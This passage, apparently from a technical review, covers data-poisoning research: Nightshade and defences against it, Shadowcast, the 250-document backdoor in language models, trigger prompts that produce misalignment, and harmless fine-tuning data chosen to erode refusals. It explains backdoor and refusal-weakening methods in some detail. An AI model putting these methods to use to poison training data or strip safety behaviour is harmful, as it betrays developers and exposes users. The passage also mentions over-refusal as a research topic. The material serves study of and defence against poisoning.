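The three public models had seen an average of 986,000 images related to each concept, yet 100 to 200 poisoned images were enough to corrupt them. This was probably because the poison arrived in an update of 100,000 images, few of which showed the concept in question. The small numbers of poisoned images are therefore evidence about updating a model, and weaker evidence about training a large one from scratch. The effect lasted through further training. When Shan and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 images and then trained it on another 200,000 clean ones, the attack still succeeded 84% of the time.

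### Spread to related concepts

Shan and colleagues found that poisoning the concept "dog" also affects related words, so users can't avoid the problem by asking for "a big puppy" instead. They measured how far other concepts were from the poisoned one in text-feature space, and recorded how often Stable Diffusion XL failed to draw each one.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | 100 poisoned images | 200 | 300 |
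|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

About 18 neighbouring concepts did nearly as badly as the target, while the great majority did no worse than in a clean model. The attacker can widen the effect by also using captions about neighbouring concepts. With 100 images, this raised the failure rate from 69% to 78% for concepts at distances of 3 to 6 from the target and barely changed the rate for the target itself.

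The effect also spreads to words that are associated with the poisoned concept but aren't similar in meaning. After Shan and colleagues poisoned an art style with 200 images, prompts that named only an artist known for that style failed more than 90% of the time. Poisoning "fantasy art" changed the pictures for "a painting by Michael Whelan", a fantasy illustrator, but didn't change pictures in the style of Van Gogh. This makes it unlikely that the model had only memorised a wrong answer for one word.

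Several attacks can coexist in one model. When Shan and colleagues made "dog" produce cats and "fantasy art" produce impressionism, a prompt with both phrases produced an impressionist cat. But enough attacks degraded the whole model. With 250 poisoned concepts, Stable Diffusion XL's images matched their prompts less closely than those of a model from 2017, even for concepts that nobody had attacked.

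That last result requires many more poisoned images than it might seem to. Poisoning 250 concepts with 100 images each takes 25,000 images, a fifth of an update that also contains 100,000 clean ones. Similar damage to the model trained from scratch required poisoning 500 concepts, or about 5% of its data.

### Can a developer strip out the perturbations?

Shan and colleagues proposed Nightshade as a tool for artists. Website owners can ask companies not to collect their images for training, but they can't enforce the request, and poisoned images would penalize companies that ignore it. Shan and colleagues released Nightshade as an app, and by 2025 people had downloaded it and Glaze almost nine million times in total, according to the University of Cambridge. Whether the poison survives a developer's countermeasures therefore matters to artists as well as to attackers.

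In the Nightshade paper's tests, which used 300 poisoned images per concept, changes to the training pipeline did little to stop the attack. Discarding images with an unusually high training loss removed 47% of the poison and 10% of the clean data, but the remaining 159 poisoned images were still enough for the attack to work. The software that had caught 89% of the mislabelled pairs caught only 47% of Nightshade's. Replacing every caption with one written by another model lowered the attack's success rate by less than six percentage points, because the captioning model still generates "dog" for a poisoned image of a dog, which is the caption the attack needs.

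Shan and colleagues suggest why other models are hard to fool with this perturbation. It shifts an image's features in the encoder of an image generator, which has to preserve fine detail. Models that match pictures to text rely on broader content, so the perturbation hardly affects them. Shan and colleagues concede that a developer might build a filter that is sensitive to the perturbation.

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) learns what the perturbation looks like from poisoned examples. The protection apps are public, so anyone can make as many of these examples as they like by running the apps on clean images. Given a new image, LightShed reconstructs the perturbation, uses the reconstruction to decide whether the image is poisoned, and subtracts the perturbation if it is. It flagged 99.98% of Nightshade images and no clean ones.

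Shan and colleagues argued that even if detectors were good, artists would get what they wanted, because a developer who could spot the altered images would leave them out of training. LightShed weakens that argument because a developer can clean the images and train on them anyway. LightShed is a less complete defence against a malicious attacker, who could use a private method instead of the public app. Foerster and colleagues report that one LightShed model recognises several kinds of perturbation, but it learned from schemes that were available to study.

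A developer may not need a specialised tool. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need…*, gave protected images to ordinary image-editing models with prompts such as "Denoise the image". These models compress an image, add noise and rebuild it using what they have learned about clean pictures, losing the perturbation in the process. This worked in all eight case studies. On Mist, another tool against style copying, people preferred the results to LightShed's. The case studies did not include Nightshade, so this is indirect evidence, and running a large editing model on hundreds of millions of images would be expensive. But Pleimling and colleagues also found that newer and larger models removed more of the perturbation, and an artist can't protect a picture again once someone has copied it.

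The perturbations may be part of the explanation. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, analysed what Glaze and Nightshade add to a picture. They found regular patterns that follow the picture's content, unlike random noise, which would be spread evenly over coarse and fine detail. Regular patterns are easier to learn and subtract. Applying both tools to the same picture made the patterns easier to detect.

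Martin and colleagues also report that protected images stayed grouped by what they show, and they describe the change as a deformation of features rather than a "semantic dislocation". They examined how a detection and removal model represents the images, whereas Nightshade's premise is that a dog's features end up near a cat's in the encoder of an image generator. The two findings are compatible if the perturbation moves features a long way in the generator's encoder and only a little elsewhere, which is also what Shan and colleagues saw with caption-matching software.

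### Shadowcast and models that describe images

*Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in text. In the main example, the attacker wants the model to identify photographs of Donald Trump as Joe Biden. The attacker takes photographs of Biden, changes each pixel by at most 8 levels so that each photograph's features match those of a Trump photograph, and adds captions that name Biden. To a person, each picture matches its caption, but the model learns to associate Trump's features with Biden's name.

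Each caption starts as a model's description of the unaltered photograph, which a language model then rewrites to stress the concept the attacker wants. This process matters most for what Xu and colleagues call a persuasion attack, which aims to make the model give a misleading account rather than a wrong name. For example, the attacker alters photographs of salads and fruit so that their features match those of hamburgers and fries, and pairs them with captions that truthfully explain why the salads and fruit are healthy. After training on these pairs, the model describes a hamburger as a good source of vitamins when asked about it.

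They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 3,500 clean captioned images plus the poisoned ones, and tested it on 200 new photographs per task. When the attack aimed to make the model give a wrong name, an answer counted as a success if it mentioned the attacker's concept and not the true one. Thirty poisoned images gave a success rate above 60%. Fifty, equal to 1.4% of the clean data, raised it to over 95% for the task involving Trump and Biden, and over 80% for a task in which the model mistook a check-engine light for a low-fuel light. Scores on two general benchmarks hardly changed.

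The developer in these experiments kept the image encoder frozen, which is common for such models and makes a collision easiest. The persuasion results also need to be compared with a baseline, because on one of the two tasks, whether video games are good for children's physical health, the clean model already output "yes" for about half the photographs.

An attacker often won't know which model the developer will use, so Xu and colleagues also crafted images with two other models, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, whose encoders differ from LLaVA's. The attack was weaker but generally still worked, and more poisoned images made it stronger in seven of the eight combinations of task and model. The exception was the junk-food task with images from MiniGPT-v2.

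JPEG compression also hindered this attack less than it had hindered Chen and colleagues' attack. The attack stayed effective on three of the four tasks, and usually improved when the attacker allowed for compression while crafting the images. Random cropping and resizing did not stop it either. Xu and colleagues did not test any purpose-built defence, and four pairs of concepts are too few to show which pairs the attack would fail on.

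### Tying a topic to one answer in text

With text, an attacker can give a whole topic a fixed answer without changing any features. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) describes attacks that select training examples by topic, such as politics, or by a name they contain, and then change the answers the model is meant to learn for them. The new answer can be a label, such as "negative", or have a general quality, such as containing an insult. Some of these attacks need no trigger, so the model responds in the new way whenever the topic comes up.

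Jagielski and colleagues tested this on a small scale with film reviews. They found clusters of similar reviews and added mislabelled ones to a dataset used to train BERT, an older language model, to tell praise from criticism. On the five worst-hit clusters, the error rate rose by an average of 30 points when they added two mislabelled reviews for each review in the cluster, but by less than 4 when they added one for every two.

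Topic poisoning outweighs the honest answers within one group but leaves the groups unchanged, so the model can still tell topics apart. The number of poisoned examples needed depends on how many honest ones there are. Topic poisoning also usually needs wrong labels, and Xu and colleagues point out that people can find poisoned text by reading it. A bridging example or a collision instead makes the learner treat some inputs as part of a different group, so its effect depends mainly on its position in feature space.

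## How few examples are enough?

The successful attacks reported so far used from one photograph to 500, and from a tiny fraction of a percent of the training data to more than 1%. The last column of the table gives the attack success rate unless otherwise noted. The studies define success differently, and Shan and colleagues use the loosest definition.

| Study and setting | Aim | Crafted examples | Share of training data | What the attacker had | Correct labels? | Result |
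|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues, new output layer | One photograph | 1 | 0.06% | The exact network | Yes | 100% |
| Aghakhani and colleagues, new output layer | One photograph | 5 | 1% | 18 similar networks | Yes | 42.5% |
| Shafahi and colleagues, fine-tuning | One photograph | 50 | 0.1% | The starting network | Yes, with a faint copy of the target | 60% |
| Huang and colleagues, fine-tuning | One photograph | 25 | 0.05% | The starting network | Yes | 100% |
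| Geiping and colleagues, from scratch | One photograph | 500 | 1% | The network's design | Yes | 90% |
| Carlini, pseudo-labels on CIFAR-10 | One photograph | 50 | 0.1% of the unlabelled data | The training method and a labelled example | No labels | 71% |
| Chen and colleagues, from scratch | One car, from new angles | 500 | 1% | The network's design | Yes | 90% |
| Jagielski and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | One subgroup | 126 | 0.5% | A separate set of similar data | No | Error rate up 74 points |
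| Shan and colleagues, updating Stable Diffusion XL | One concept | 200 | 0.2% | The model itself | Yes | 91% |
| *Shadowcast*, fine-tuning LLaVA | One person's name | 50 | 1.4% | The model itself | Yes | Over 95% |
| *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, from scratch | Gibberish after a trigger | 250 | 0.00016% (largest model) | Nothing about the model | Not applicable | Worked at every model size |

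Few of the studies searched for the smallest number of examples that would work, so these numbers are not minimums. They also don't grow with the size of the attacker's target. Targeting one photograph took 500 crafted images when the developer trained from scratch, but targeting a whole concept took 200 when the developer was only updating a model.

### How much data makes a learner safe?

Theorists have approached the question from the developer's side, by asking how much clean data a learner needs before an attacker can do little harm. Blum and colleagues call a test input attackable if some set of correctly labelled examples, added to the training data, would make the learner misclassify it. The attackable rate is the probability that a randomly drawn test input is attackable. For a learner $A$, a training set $S$ and a true rule $h^*$, it is

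$$\Pr_x\big[\,A(S \cup P)(x) \neq h^*(x) \text{ for some set } P \text{ labelled by } h^*\,\big]$$

The attacker can choose a different set $P$ for every input, so a learner with a very low error rate can still have an attackable rate near 100%.

Correctly labelled poison can change only so much in a learner that fits its training data perfectly, provided the true rule is among those the learner can choose. The true rule fits both the original data and the poison, so the learner can always find a rule that fits both. If all the rules that fit the original data agree on an input, the poison cannot change the answer for that input. This is also why these attacks barely affect overall accuracy, since with enough clean data every rule that fits has a low error rate. But a network with more weights than training examples can fit them in a great many ways, so this limit gives it very little protection.

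Linear classifiers do badly by this measure. Blum and colleagues prove that with two or more features, no amount of clean data can guarantee a low attackable rate. Their proof can be pictured on a sphere that the true boundary cuts in a circle. All the real data lie on that circle and are correctly labeled "positive". To attack a target point on it, the attacker draws a second circle of the same size that touches the first only at that point. The attacker adds as many examples from the second circle as there are training examples. These lie on the negative side of the true boundary, so they are correctly labeled "negative". The learner now has a positive circle and a negative circle, and the target lies on both. Nothing in the data shows which circle marks the true boundary, so any learner gets the target wrong half the time.

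The proof places every real example exactly on the boundary, which is unusual. If there is a margin between the data and the boundary, a learner can be safe, but the amount of data it needs can grow exponentially with the number of features. For some tasks with $n$ features and a margin of 1/8, keeping the attackable rate below $\varepsilon$ takes more than

$$\frac{e^{(n-1)/128}}{192\,\varepsilon}$$

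examples. With the 2,048 features of InceptionV3 and a rate of 1%, this comes to about 4.6 million. That attacker can add as many examples as the training set contains. A maximum-margin classifier can need nearly 1.2 million examples against an attacker who adds only one. In so many dimensions, training examples tend to lie far apart, so a single point just across the true boundary can easily be closer to the target than any example of the target's own class. The lone point on the number line moved the boundary in the same way. These figures come from data constructed to be as difficult as possible, and real data may be much easier to protect.

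A limit on the attacker's budget makes the developer's task easier. If the attacker can add at most $t$ examples, the learner needs roughly

$$m \approx \frac{d\,t}{\varepsilon}$$

training examples, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. Here $\varepsilon$ is the attackable rate the developer will accept, and $d$ is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the learner's rules are. It is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers on $n$ features, it is $n+1$.

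With 50,000 examples and an acceptable rate of 1%, a learner could withstand about 50 poisons if $d = 10$, but fewer than one if $d = 2{,}049$. The formula gives only the number guaranteed in the worst case, so a real model with $d = 2{,}049$ might withstand more.

The learner gets this guarantee by dividing its data at random into $10t+1$ blocks, training a classifier on each and taking a majority vote. The attacker can contaminate at most $t$ blocks, so the vote is wrong only on inputs that at least $4t+1$ uncontaminated classifiers misclassify. The argument does not depend on the poisons' labels, so it also holds when those labels are wrong. Requiring correct labels does not make the learner's problem fundamentally easier in the worst case, although it may for a particular learner.

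### A lethal dose for each input

The VC dimension describes a whole family of rules, but earlier experiments found large differences between individual targets. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a limit that applies to each input separately. Let $n$ now be the number of clean examples that the best possible learner needs to get a particular input right, and let $N$ be the size of the training set. They conjecture that no defence can withstand more than about

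$$\frac{N}{n}$$

poisoned examples. The intuition is that a learner needs to see $n$ examples to understand the task. If an attacker has poisoned $N/n$ of the $N$ examples, a random sample of $n$ will contain one poison on average.

With 50,000 training examples, the limit is about 1,000 poisons (2% of the data) when $n = 50$ and about 100 (0.2%) when $n = 500$. An input that is ten times harder to learn therefore takes a tenth as many poisons to corrupt. This ratio is more informative than either count because the conjecture leaves a constant factor unspecified.

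Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture only in special cases. The simplest is pure memorisation, in which each of $k$ equally common inputs has its own unrelated label. The learner needs on the order of $k$ examples before it is likely to have seen a given input. As in Jagielski and colleagues' proof about subgroups, about $N/k$ poisons are enough to corrupt the answer for that input.

Another proved case applies when each of $k$ classes forms a cloud of examples around its own centre, with the same spread in every direction (a Gaussian distribution). The limit on how many poisons an input can withstand is then on the order of $N\Delta/k$, where $N$ is the number of training examples and $\Delta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that increases with the difference between the input's distances to the two nearest class centres. With ten classes and 50,000 examples, an input that is one standard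 deviation closer to its own centre than to the next could withstand very roughly 1,900 poisons. If it is only a tenth of a standard deviation closer, the number falls to about 200.

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reached a compatible conclusion in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, which studies attacks on a linear classifier's overall accuracy. Such classifiers can resist poisoning when the classes are far apart, examples within a class vary little, and the attacker can place poisons only in a small region.

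The conjecture assumes a stronger attacker than most of those in the table, one who knows the distribution of the clean data, can remove training examples as well as add them, and doesn't have to label them correctly. It also limits how many poisons the best defence could withstand, and ordinary training can fail with far fewer. If a good learner needed 20 photographs to tell dogs from fish, for instance, the best defence could withstand about 90 poisons in the 1,801 images used by Shafahi and colleagues. Their attack needed only one because the training procedure wasn't designed to resist it.

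### Why can the number stay constant?

The conjecture implies that larger training sets should withstand more poisons if the task stays equally hard. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports a result that seems to contradict this. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. In the main comparison, each model received about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

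Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attacker wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

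Extra clean data seems to have little effect on the attack even when model size stays the same. Souly and colleagues trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and the attack worked about equally well. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones they needed. So there is no need to assume that larger models learn just enough more from each example to offset the extra clean text.

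All these attacks planted a trigger rather than changing a general concept, such as what the model treats as an insult or how it describes a company. The figure of 250 documents is therefore evidence about how many examples it takes to add a response to a rare phrase, but only weak evidence about changing the model's response to ordinary inputs.

The rarity of the trigger may explain why the number stays constant. In a linear model, an example changes the weight on a feature in proportion to that feature's value. The trigger's value is zero in clean examples that don't contain it, so they don't change its weight, however many there are. Readers discussing *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, an online post about making models favour a chosen person or institution, similarly suggested that clean data "push back" against a general change in attitude but not against a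 backdoor whose trigger they never contain.

If this is right, the share of poisoned data should matter more when the attack has no trigger. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports that 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000, and concludes that the share matters rather than the count. This comparison is suggestive, but both counts might have been above some minimum needed for the attack to work. The Nightshade experiments provide better evidence, because the number of poisoned images needed to corrupt a concept grew in proportion to the number of clean images related to it.

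General damage to a language model also grows with the share of corrupted text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, $\Delta$, at different poisoned shares $\varepsilon$. They found approximately

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Here a little more poison does a little more damage, and there is no trigger to learn. But each comparison used the same total amount of text, so the count and the share rose together. The result doesn't show which one matters.

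In a more direct test, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026, *Homeopathic Learning*) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice. This made 19% to 25% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned, meaning roughly that they expressed harmful aims or gave harmful advice. Adding 30,000 ordinary instructions lowered the rate to between 3.4% and 6.4%, close to the original model's 4.8%. They then added the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." to the risky examples as a trigger. With the same 30,000 ordinary instructions, 49% to 54% of the model's answers were misaligned when the trigger was present, and about 3% to 5% were otherwise.

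The clean data diluted the untriggered behaviour but not the triggered behaviour, as the explanation predicts. The trigger prompt asks for bad behaviour, which might account for some of the difference. However, a meaningless tag also triggered the behaviour, at rates of 39% to 44%, with 6,000 risky examples and the same clean data. Each setting had only two to four runs, but the gaps are large.

Rarity doesn't guarantee that a constant number of examples will be enough in every kind of training. Clarke and colleagues cite an attack on the human preference data used to train chatbots, which failed to produce a universal backdoor when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned. In some tests, Souly and colleagues needed more poisoned examples when they packed many into each batch, the group of examples a model processes in one step. They suspect that the model has to train on poisoned data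 in a minimum number of separate steps.

The constant number is also compatible with the lethal dose conjecture, which concerns the best possible defence. These models had no defence, so they could fail at any number of poisons below the limit. The number of clean examples a learner needs, $n$, also depends on the input. If a model can learn how to respond to a trigger only from text that contains it, much as in memorisation, then $n$ would be around a billion for a phrase that appears once in a billion documents. Even an enormous training set would then have a very small lethal dose. A learner that treated unfamiliar phrases as noise would need far fewer clean examples and could withstand many more poisons, but ordinary training evidently doesn't produce one.

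### The leverage of points near a boundary

Ordinary data can also be sparse in the region between two classes. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, studied the effect of relabelling a few examples there. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the average features of two classes. They define an ambiguous band around the midpoint, made up of the feature positions $z$ for which

$$\left|\left(z - \frac{\mu_1+\mu_2}{2}\right)\cdot(\mu_1-\mu_2)\right| \le \varepsilon$$

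Here $\varepsilon$ sets the width of the band, which contains few training examples. In the experiments, giving five to ten of these examples the attacker's label raised the model's probability of assigning the band to the attacker's class to over 95%.

To explain this, they approximate the change in the model's weights as

$$\Delta\theta \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\,H^{-1}\sum_{\text{poisons}} \nabla_\theta\,\ell$$

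where $\eta$ is the step size, $\ell$ is the loss on a poisoned example, and $H$ measures how sharply the loss on clean data rises as the weights change. The inverse $H^{-1}$ is large in directions where the weights can move without much effect on the clean loss. An example that pushes the weights in such a direction can therefore have a large effect while overall accuracy barely changes. Feng and colleagues report that a relabelled point in the band moved the weights about ten times as far as one deep inside a class. This is related to the rarity explanation, because in both cases the clean data put up little resistance.

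The affected inputs were already close to the boundary, so a small movement was enough to change their labels. The result does not mean that ten examples can relabel a whole class. The attacker also gave the relabelled points wrong labels, unlike in the clean-label attacks in the table.

Feng and colleagues used this finding to build a backdoor attack. They design a faint trigger that moves an image's features into the ambiguous region, and report success rates of at least 90% with no more than 0.01% of the training data poisoned. That would be five images in a dataset the size of CIFAR-10. They also report that nine earlier backdoor attacks needed to poison between 0.05% (Narcissus) and 10% (WaNet) of the data to exceed 90% success. BadNets, one of the earliest, needed 7%. Even among attacks with similar aims, the share of poisoned data needed depends heavily on how the attacker designs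 the examples.

### When clean data make the poison stronger

Clarke and colleagues found that adding more clean data can turn a failed attack into a successful one. The rarity explanation suggests that the added data should make no difference if they never contain the trigger.

Clarke and colleagues instructed one copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael, producing 5,000 lists that contained no German. This setup relies on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output that has no visible connection to the trait. A second copy trained only on those lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users or for no named user. After training on the mixture, the second copy answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and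 on none of the others.

Longer training doesn't explain the change. When the model trained on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture required, it never answered in German. Using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced German in at most 4% of answers. Clarke and colleagues also kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the share that was poisoned. The attack failed when all the lists were clean or all were poisoned, and worked best, at 59%, when 30% were poisoned.

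The effect also appears outside subliminal learning. In another experiment, the model learned old-fashioned bird names from prompts mentioning Michael, and Clarke and colleagues measured how often it answered other questions like someone from the 19th century. Adding modern bird names under other users' names raised the rate from 8% to 72%. They also found the effect in a small image classifier. They trained it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, all marked with a white patch and labelled "7", along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The classifier then called 9.8% of patched test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 a "7". Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 more 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%.

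Clarke and colleagues explain these results with a small regression model. Every poisoned example has two features that could account for the unusual behaviour, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael). Let $b_{\text{task}}$ and $b_{\text{trig}}$ be the parts of the behaviour that the learner attributes to each, and let the full behaviour have size 1. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the learner minimises, on average,

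$$n_p(1-b_{\text{task}}-b_{\text{trig}})^2 + q\,n_c\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + a\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2$$

The first term is the error on the poisoned examples. The second is the error on the clean ones, which contain the task but not the behaviour. The number $q$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The last two terms penalise large changes from the original model. The penalty on the task, $a$, is much smaller than the penalty on the trigger, $c$, because the task affects the network's features far more strongly than a single name does.

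Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$\frac{b_{\text{trig}}}{b_{\text{task}}} = \frac{a+q\,n_c}{c}, \qquad b_{\text{trig}} = \frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

Without clean data, the ratio is only $a/c$, so the learner attributes almost everything to the task. The trained model then behaves normally in conversation, where nobody asks it to continue lists of numbers. Clean examples of the same task count against that attribution and make the trigger the better explanation. The table uses Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, with perfectly matched tasks ($q = 1$).

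| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Share of the behaviour attributed to the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 76% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 25% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 6% |

The last two rows show why a minimum count remains. The share cannot exceed $1/(1+c/n_p)$, however much clean data there is. In the experiment with 100,000 clean lists, the model began to learn the backdoor at about 500 poisoned lists.

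The model also predicts that unrelated clean data won't help, since $q$ is then zero. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the rate of German answers fell to 0%. Measurements of the network's activations are broadly consistent with the model. Training on poisoned lists alone shifted the activations slightly towards German, for prompts with and without the name Michael. Training on the mixture shifted them strongly towards German for Michael and hardly at all for other names.

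Some results don't fit the regression. It predicts that poison alone will never work, but 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones planted the backdoor in a different model, Gemma-3-4b-it. The regression also has no term for the choice of optimiser, which mattered. With plain stochastic gradient descent, Gemma never learned to answer in German.

The rarity explanation therefore needs a qualification, because clean examples without the trigger can rule out other explanations for the poisoned behaviour even though they don't directly change the trigger's weight. This may not have been an obstacle for Souly and colleagues because each of their poisoned documents already provided a contrast, with ordinary text before the trigger and gibberish after it.

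Dilution with clean data also seems to need a trigger to strengthen an attack. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the examples, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. Their experiments used small models, and they did not test whether clean data can strengthen an attack on unaltered inputs. But for triggered attacks, the same 5,000 examples can have no visible effect or a very large one, depending on the rest of the dataset, and a developer who checked those lists by training a model on them alone would have found nothing wrong.

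## Can harmless training data move a language model's line between answering and refusing?

Safety training creates a boundary between the requests a language model answers and those it refuses. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing such requests. The model may answer a request on one try and refuse it on another, so each request has a probability of refusal. The refusal boundary is where that probability passes one half.

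A model's line between answering and refusing never quite matches the line between harmful and harmless requests. *EVOREFUSE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for a "dangerous" cake that could "explode with flavour", which a model might refuse because of those words. Researchers call refusing a harmless request over-refusal. A training example that answers such a request is harmless and correctly labelled, but it trains the model to answer something it used to refuse.

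### From ten harmful examples to ordinary data

Developers often fine-tune a finished chat model on their own examples, and some companies let customers do this to models whose weights stay private. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether models still refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, then sent each model 330 such requests. The table gives the share of replies that GPT-4 gave the worst of five harmfulness ratings.

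| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8%, 88.8% | 0.3%, 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8%, 91.8% | 0.3%, 80.0% |
| 10 harmless examples with an obedient persona | 0%, 87.3% | 0%, 68.2% |
| Alpaca | 5.5%, 31.8% | 0.3%, 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5%, 23.9% | 0.6%, 12.1% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents and removed most of its refusals. The persona examples contained nothing openly harmful, and none of the moderation tools that Qi and colleagues tried flagged them. But when they tested the model, they addressed it by the persona's name and gave it the same instructions as in training, so the persona result is closer to a backdoor than to a general shift in what the model refuses.

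Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers, contain no such cue. Training on them did less damage, but a developer could cause that damage unintentionally. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget some of its safety training, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with it. They also warned that attackers might look for the harmless data that weaken refusals most.

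He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, found such data in the Alpaca and Dolly datasets. They ranked harmless examples by their similarity to a few harmful ones, measured using either the model's features or its gradients. The gradient version relies on the same reasoning as gradient matching.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 examples at a time and measured the share of 520 harmful requests that got a reply with the worst rating. The rate was 13% with random Alpaca examples, 66.5% with the Alpaca examples most similar to harmful ones in gradients, and 71% with those most similar in features. Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8%. With Dolly examples, the rates were 8.2% for random selection, 53.3% for gradient similarity and 31.8% for feature similarity.

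Many of the selected examples were lists or maths problems. Even randomly chosen lists and maths problems from Alpaca weakened refusals, to 39.4% and 56.3% respectively. He and colleagues conjecture that refusal depends heavily on the first few words of a reply. Training on answers that start with a numbered list may make an opening apology less likely.

Similarity in features did not reliably predict damage, however. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the 100 examples most similar to harmful ones gave a rate of 18.3%, and the 100 least similar gave 47.3%. Similarity did predict damage in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), where harmless recordings chosen for their similarity to harmful ones raised the success rate of harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87%.

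### Does the harmless data need to resemble harmful data?

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 random Alpaca examples, and the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe reply rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. They also used two published rankings to select the examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, and tested these on three versions of the model, two of which had extra safety training. Fine-tuning on the selected examples gave unsafe reply rates of 53% to 71%, compared with 63% to 83% for random ones. In one of the six comparisons, the selected examples led to a higher rate of unsafe replies than the random ones.

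So training data can do this damage without resembling harmful data, although resemblance can make it worse. The training method mattered more in these experiments. The 75.4% rate came from updating all the model's weights, which also lowered its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by nearly 14 points. When Guo and colleagues repeated the training with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, the rate was 2.4% and the MMLU score barely changed. With 5,000 examples, LoRA no longer gave much protection, and the rate reached 44.8%.

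This leaves open whether any harmless data can move the boundary under the gentler method, when ordinary examples hardly affect it.

### A general change or a narrow exception

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Offset Learning* that harmless training data can move a model's line between answering and refusing. They explain that fine-tuning a model on harmful requests with harmful answers teaches it to answer where it used to refuse. Fine-tuning it on ordinary answers to harmless requests that it also refuses teaches the same change. If the model learns this as a general reduction in refusing, the change will carry over to harmful requests that never appeared in training. Wang and colleagues call this safety offset learning.

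They argue that it happens only if the model is initially strongly inclined to refuse the training requests and the requests don't share a surface cue that lets the model learn a narrow exception.

A simplified formula, which is not Wang and colleagues' own, shows how the conditions work together. Let $s(x)$ be a score that is positive when the model refuses request $x$ and negative when it answers. Fine-tuning could lower the score of every request by the same amount $\delta$:

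$$s'(x) = s(x) - \delta$$

Any harmful request with a score below $\delta$ would then get an answer. If the model only just refuses the training requests, a small $\delta$ is enough to fit them, and few harmful requests are affected. If it refuses them firmly, $\delta$ has to be large. But suppose that all the training requests share a cue, and let $k(x)$ be 1 when the cue is present and 0 otherwise. The model can then fit them with

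$$s'(x) = s(x) - \delta\,k(x)$$

Harmful requests without the cue keep their old scores, however large $\delta$ is. The cue works like the trigger in a backdoor.

### The keyword test

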